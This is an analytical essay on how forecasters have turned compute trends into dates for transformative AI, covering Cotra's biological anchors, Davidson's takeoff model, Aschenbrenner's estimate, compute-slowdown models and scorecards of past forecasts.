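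In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where Naam adjusted the figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

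Part of the gap comes from how people measure time. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR uses, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The benchmark figure is also projected from the ECI, not measured directly. Employees choose which tasks to give to AI, so their requests may not be a fair sample of their work.

A constant gap would delay a given ability without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate. But Naam also reports that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart. Four months is short, but if the difference in growth rates persists, the delay will keep growing, and the dates in the table will apply only to tasks like METR's.

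## How have forecasters turned remaining compute into dates, and how have they fared?

Forecasters choose the amount of compute that some level of ability should need, measure how far today's models are from it, and divide by a growth rate. They have predicted the size of training runs fairly well, usually to within a factor of about two. They have done much worse at predicting what the trained models could do, mostly underestimating it. The best-known forecast of this kind, from 2020, gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052. Some forecasters now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, but they rely more on signs that AI is speeding up research than on remaining compute.

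### The shared procedure

To predict when AI will gain an ability, forecasters use the same calculation that gives a date for a run of 2e29 FLOP, but replace the physical limit with the compute they expect the ability to require. They usually count effective compute. Outsiders can estimate today's compute and its growth from data, but the requirement is much harder to estimate because nobody has yet trained a model with the ability.

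### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and considered six hypotheses, or anchors, about how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020.

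Three of the anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A fourth bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in the human genome. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history.

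For the neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

**Training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons**

A subjective second is the time the model needs to do the thinking a person does in one second. A horizon is the stretch of experience that yields one useful lesson, and larger models need more horizons. Cotra's central estimate was 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the brain, for a model with about 3e14 parameters. If the model needed 1e15 horizons of one second each, training would take 1e31 FLOP. If each horizon lasted 1e7 seconds, or nearly four months, training would take 1e38 FLOP.

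Cotra's median estimates for these anchors run from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, and Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty. The lifetime anchor starts far lower, because a brain performing 1e15 operations a second would complete about 1e24 in 30 years, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train. Cotra shifted probability away from such low values and gave the neural network anchors the most weight.

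How many years a spread of seven orders of magnitude covers depends on the growth rate. This table starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in mid-2020, with constant growth in effective compute. The slower rate is roughly what Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, assumed in a 2023 model. The faster one reflects Epoch AI's later data.

| Compute required with 2020 methods | Orders above GPT-3 | Date at 2.5-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
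|---|---|---|---|
| 1e31 FLOP | 7.5 | 2039 | 2027 |
| 1e35 FLOP | 11.5 | 2049 | 2031 |
| 1e38 FLOP | 14.5 | 2057 | 2034 |

The choice of anchor moves the date by 18 years at the slower rate and by seven at the faster rate.

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for setting rough limits on the date, even if most of the specific criticisms of it were right.

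### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about half that.

Cotra's large error was in how quickly training methods would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%, which means efficiency triples each year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

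Cotra had relied mainly on the 2020 study of image classification, in which efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative model. But efficiency has improved faster for leading language models than for image classification. Cotra had warned in the report that her estimate of efficiency gains was the part she had researched least. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed to the same weakness at the time, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research objected that using single values for such uncertain rates made the forecast overconfident.

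The lowest of the neural network anchors, 1e31 FLOP, is now fairly close. If methods have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the 9e26 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 6.6e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 1.2 orders of magnitude below the anchor, a gap that would close in about one year if effective compute kept growing at its recent rate. At Cotra's rate of efficiency gain, GPT-6 Astra would still be 3.4 orders of magnitude below it. The calculation doesn't show that 1e31 FLOP is the right requirement.

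Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason to expect biological quantities to reveal what AI would need, and thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such revolution in methods has happened, and that Cotra's framework gives plausible dates once the efficiency figure is corrected. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because it counts dates as plausible if they are close to what forecasters now expect, and transformative AI has not yet arrived to test them. Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates has still held up better than Cotra's median.

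### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added a second threshold, AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks to the amount needed to reach that threshold. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

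Crossing that gap would take ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth. Davidson expected it to take about three, with AI far beyond human ability within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten. He expected growth to speed up as partly capable AI attracted investment and took over some of the research. This feedback also made his forecast earlier than Cotra's, with a median of 2043 for AI that could do all the tasks.

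Like Cotra, Davidson assumed slow growth in efficiency. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer figures and got full automation around 2030. Faster growth alone would have moved the date only to late 2034, but Crox also cut the compute requirement about 5,000-fold, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 methods, based on a rough judgment that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

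Davidson's three-year estimate remains untested because nobody has established whether or when AI passed the 20% mark. Davidson counted the tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within a year of trying, so figures for actual use aren't enough to tell.

### Aschenbrenner's count from GPT-4

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast on past models rather than biology. He used the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to gauge what a given increase in effective compute brings, and estimated when another step of that size would be complete. He expected larger training runs to add about half an order of magnitude a year and better methods to add another half. By the end of 2027, he expected compute to have grown two to three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 and efficiency about two, with a best guess of roughly five in total. He separately counted gains from "unhobbling", such as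 letting models reason at length and use tools, and thought it strikingly plausible that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

These inputs have held up well. On the central estimate, GPT-6 Astra used 1.6 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. Threefold yearly efficiency gains over the three and a half years between the two releases add another 1.7 orders, for a total of 3.3. A steady path to five orders by the end of 2027 would have reached about 3.7 by the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between 3.3 and 3.7 is within the error of the estimates.

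It is too early to judge the date. In October 2026, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The count also fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP, at most 0.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4, so their abilities must have come mainly from the other two sources on Aschenbrenner's list.

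### What a slowdown in compute would do

All three forecasts largely assumed that compute would keep growing, at least for some years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if that growth slowed.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves through experiments, which also use compute. As good ideas become harder to find, a developer needs ever more experiments to keep up the same rate of improvement. Efficiency therefore ends up growing in proportion to experiment compute, and the whole model reduces to one line:

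**Growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute**

R&D compute means training and experiments together. If its growth rate halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. So with methods held fixed, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold, and the 400-fold increase from Grok 4 to a run of 2e29 FLOP would lengthen it about 15-fold, or nearly four doublings. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two model families and the curve appeared to flatten at the highest levels of compute.

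One forecast based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI models would then reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen after compute growth slows.

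The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits the discovery of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a cycle in which AI researchers improve AI software without more chips. Adding human staff to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, though, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

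The first year of evidence contradicts the dates but doesn't refute the mechanism. The paper's simple trend doubled the horizon every seven months, which would put a one-week horizon around 2028, about 14 months before a one-month horizon. The best models had reached about a working week by autumn 2026. METR also found that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. The proportional rule could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster in that period, but Anthropic has not published those figures.

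If the rule is right and growth in R&D compute fell from 5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 17. Going from week-long to month-long tasks would then take three years instead of less than eight months.

### From remaining compute to research speed

In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a deliberately simple model with eight parameters. In the model, the share of AI research that AI can do depends on effective compute, and both labor and compute can improve efficiency. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. The model leaves out superhuman research judgment, so it estimates when continued growth in compute and efficiency might bring about that level of automation without it.

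The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, built a more elaborate model and has revised its dates several times. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, applies the same test to all of a company's human researchers.

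| Forecast made | What the group expected | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for automated coding | – |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder: late 2029 | Slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027 | Estimates of coding speedup, and revenue |
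| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's investigation at Anthropic |

Newspapers covered the December 2025 revision as a delay. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new date for superintelligence was 2034. Within months, the group began moving its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

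That second change exposes the same weak point as Cotra's anchors. The group's model still needs a figure for the effective compute an Automated Coder would take, and originally derived it from time horizons. But as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit, nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the part of the speedup above 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months:

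5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That calculation, which uses no compute figure, gives May 2028. The current speedup is disputed. An earlier METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while an Anthropic staff survey gave 4. In the same update, Eli Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

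By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had converged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's investigation at Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%.

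The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. This method is unreliable when an observation is very unlikely under the model, because the few simulations that match it may combine extreme assumptions. In that case, the better conclusion may be that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the filtering, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

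The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's estimate, which has wide uncertainty. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Scoring the forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made the widest recent check. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

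| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
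| When AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast is from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd's forecast was only slightly better, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

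Forecasts of compute look very different:

| Forecast | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A training run costing $1 billion in 2025 | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| Epoch AI's fourfold trend, from 2024 | 8e26 FLOP in 2026 | 9e26 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 1e27 FLOP for a leading public model in late 2025 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |

All three forecasts were accurate to within a factor of about two, which is less than the likely error in the later estimates. Epoch AI's projection of how many models would exceed 1e26 FLOP did worse. Developers plan large clusters years ahead and announce many of them, so the size of the biggest runs is easier to predict than the models' abilities.

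*AI 2027* shows why compute and revenue forecasts should be scored separately, since a forecaster could get the compute exactly right and still miss the revenue badly. It put training compute for late 2025 at about twice its actual level. It also had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

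Todd gives two reasons for the underestimates. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began with reasoning models would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Todd had also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equal progress. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark can seem stuck for a long time and then rise very quickly.

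### The case for later dates

Sceptics of short timelines can accept all of these results. Most of the forecasts that proved too low concerned benchmarks or problems with checkable answers, and a period of 18 months that included a shift to reasoning models is weak evidence about the next ten years. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, an essay from November 2026, concedes that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and says this makes the absence of large effects on growth, jobs and daily life more puzzling. If models can improve so much on tests without changing the economy much, a transformative system may need much more compute than test scores suggest.

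That possibility is more serious because rapid growth in compute may end before developers reach the target. Suppose transformative AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, developers will get there in 3.4 years. But if budgets stop rising after two years, compute might then grow only 1.4-fold a year and efficiency, slowing in proportion, 1.26-fold. The remaining 1.6 orders of magnitude would take nearly seven years, for a total of almost nine. A forecaster who was right about the target and today's growth rates, but assumed those rates would continue, would predict a date more than five years too early.

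This argument holds only if the target is far enough away that spending reaches its ceiling first, and if AI cannot keep improving its own methods once compute slows. Predictions of a spending ceiling have so far been too early, and the acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the second condition, though neither condition has really been tested.

In OpenAI's projections, growth in compute slows only after about 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the slowdown will come too late to affect that milestone. If 2027 and 2028 pass without it, any compute still needed will be added at the slower rate, and each further order of magnitude of compute could take several years instead of less than one.
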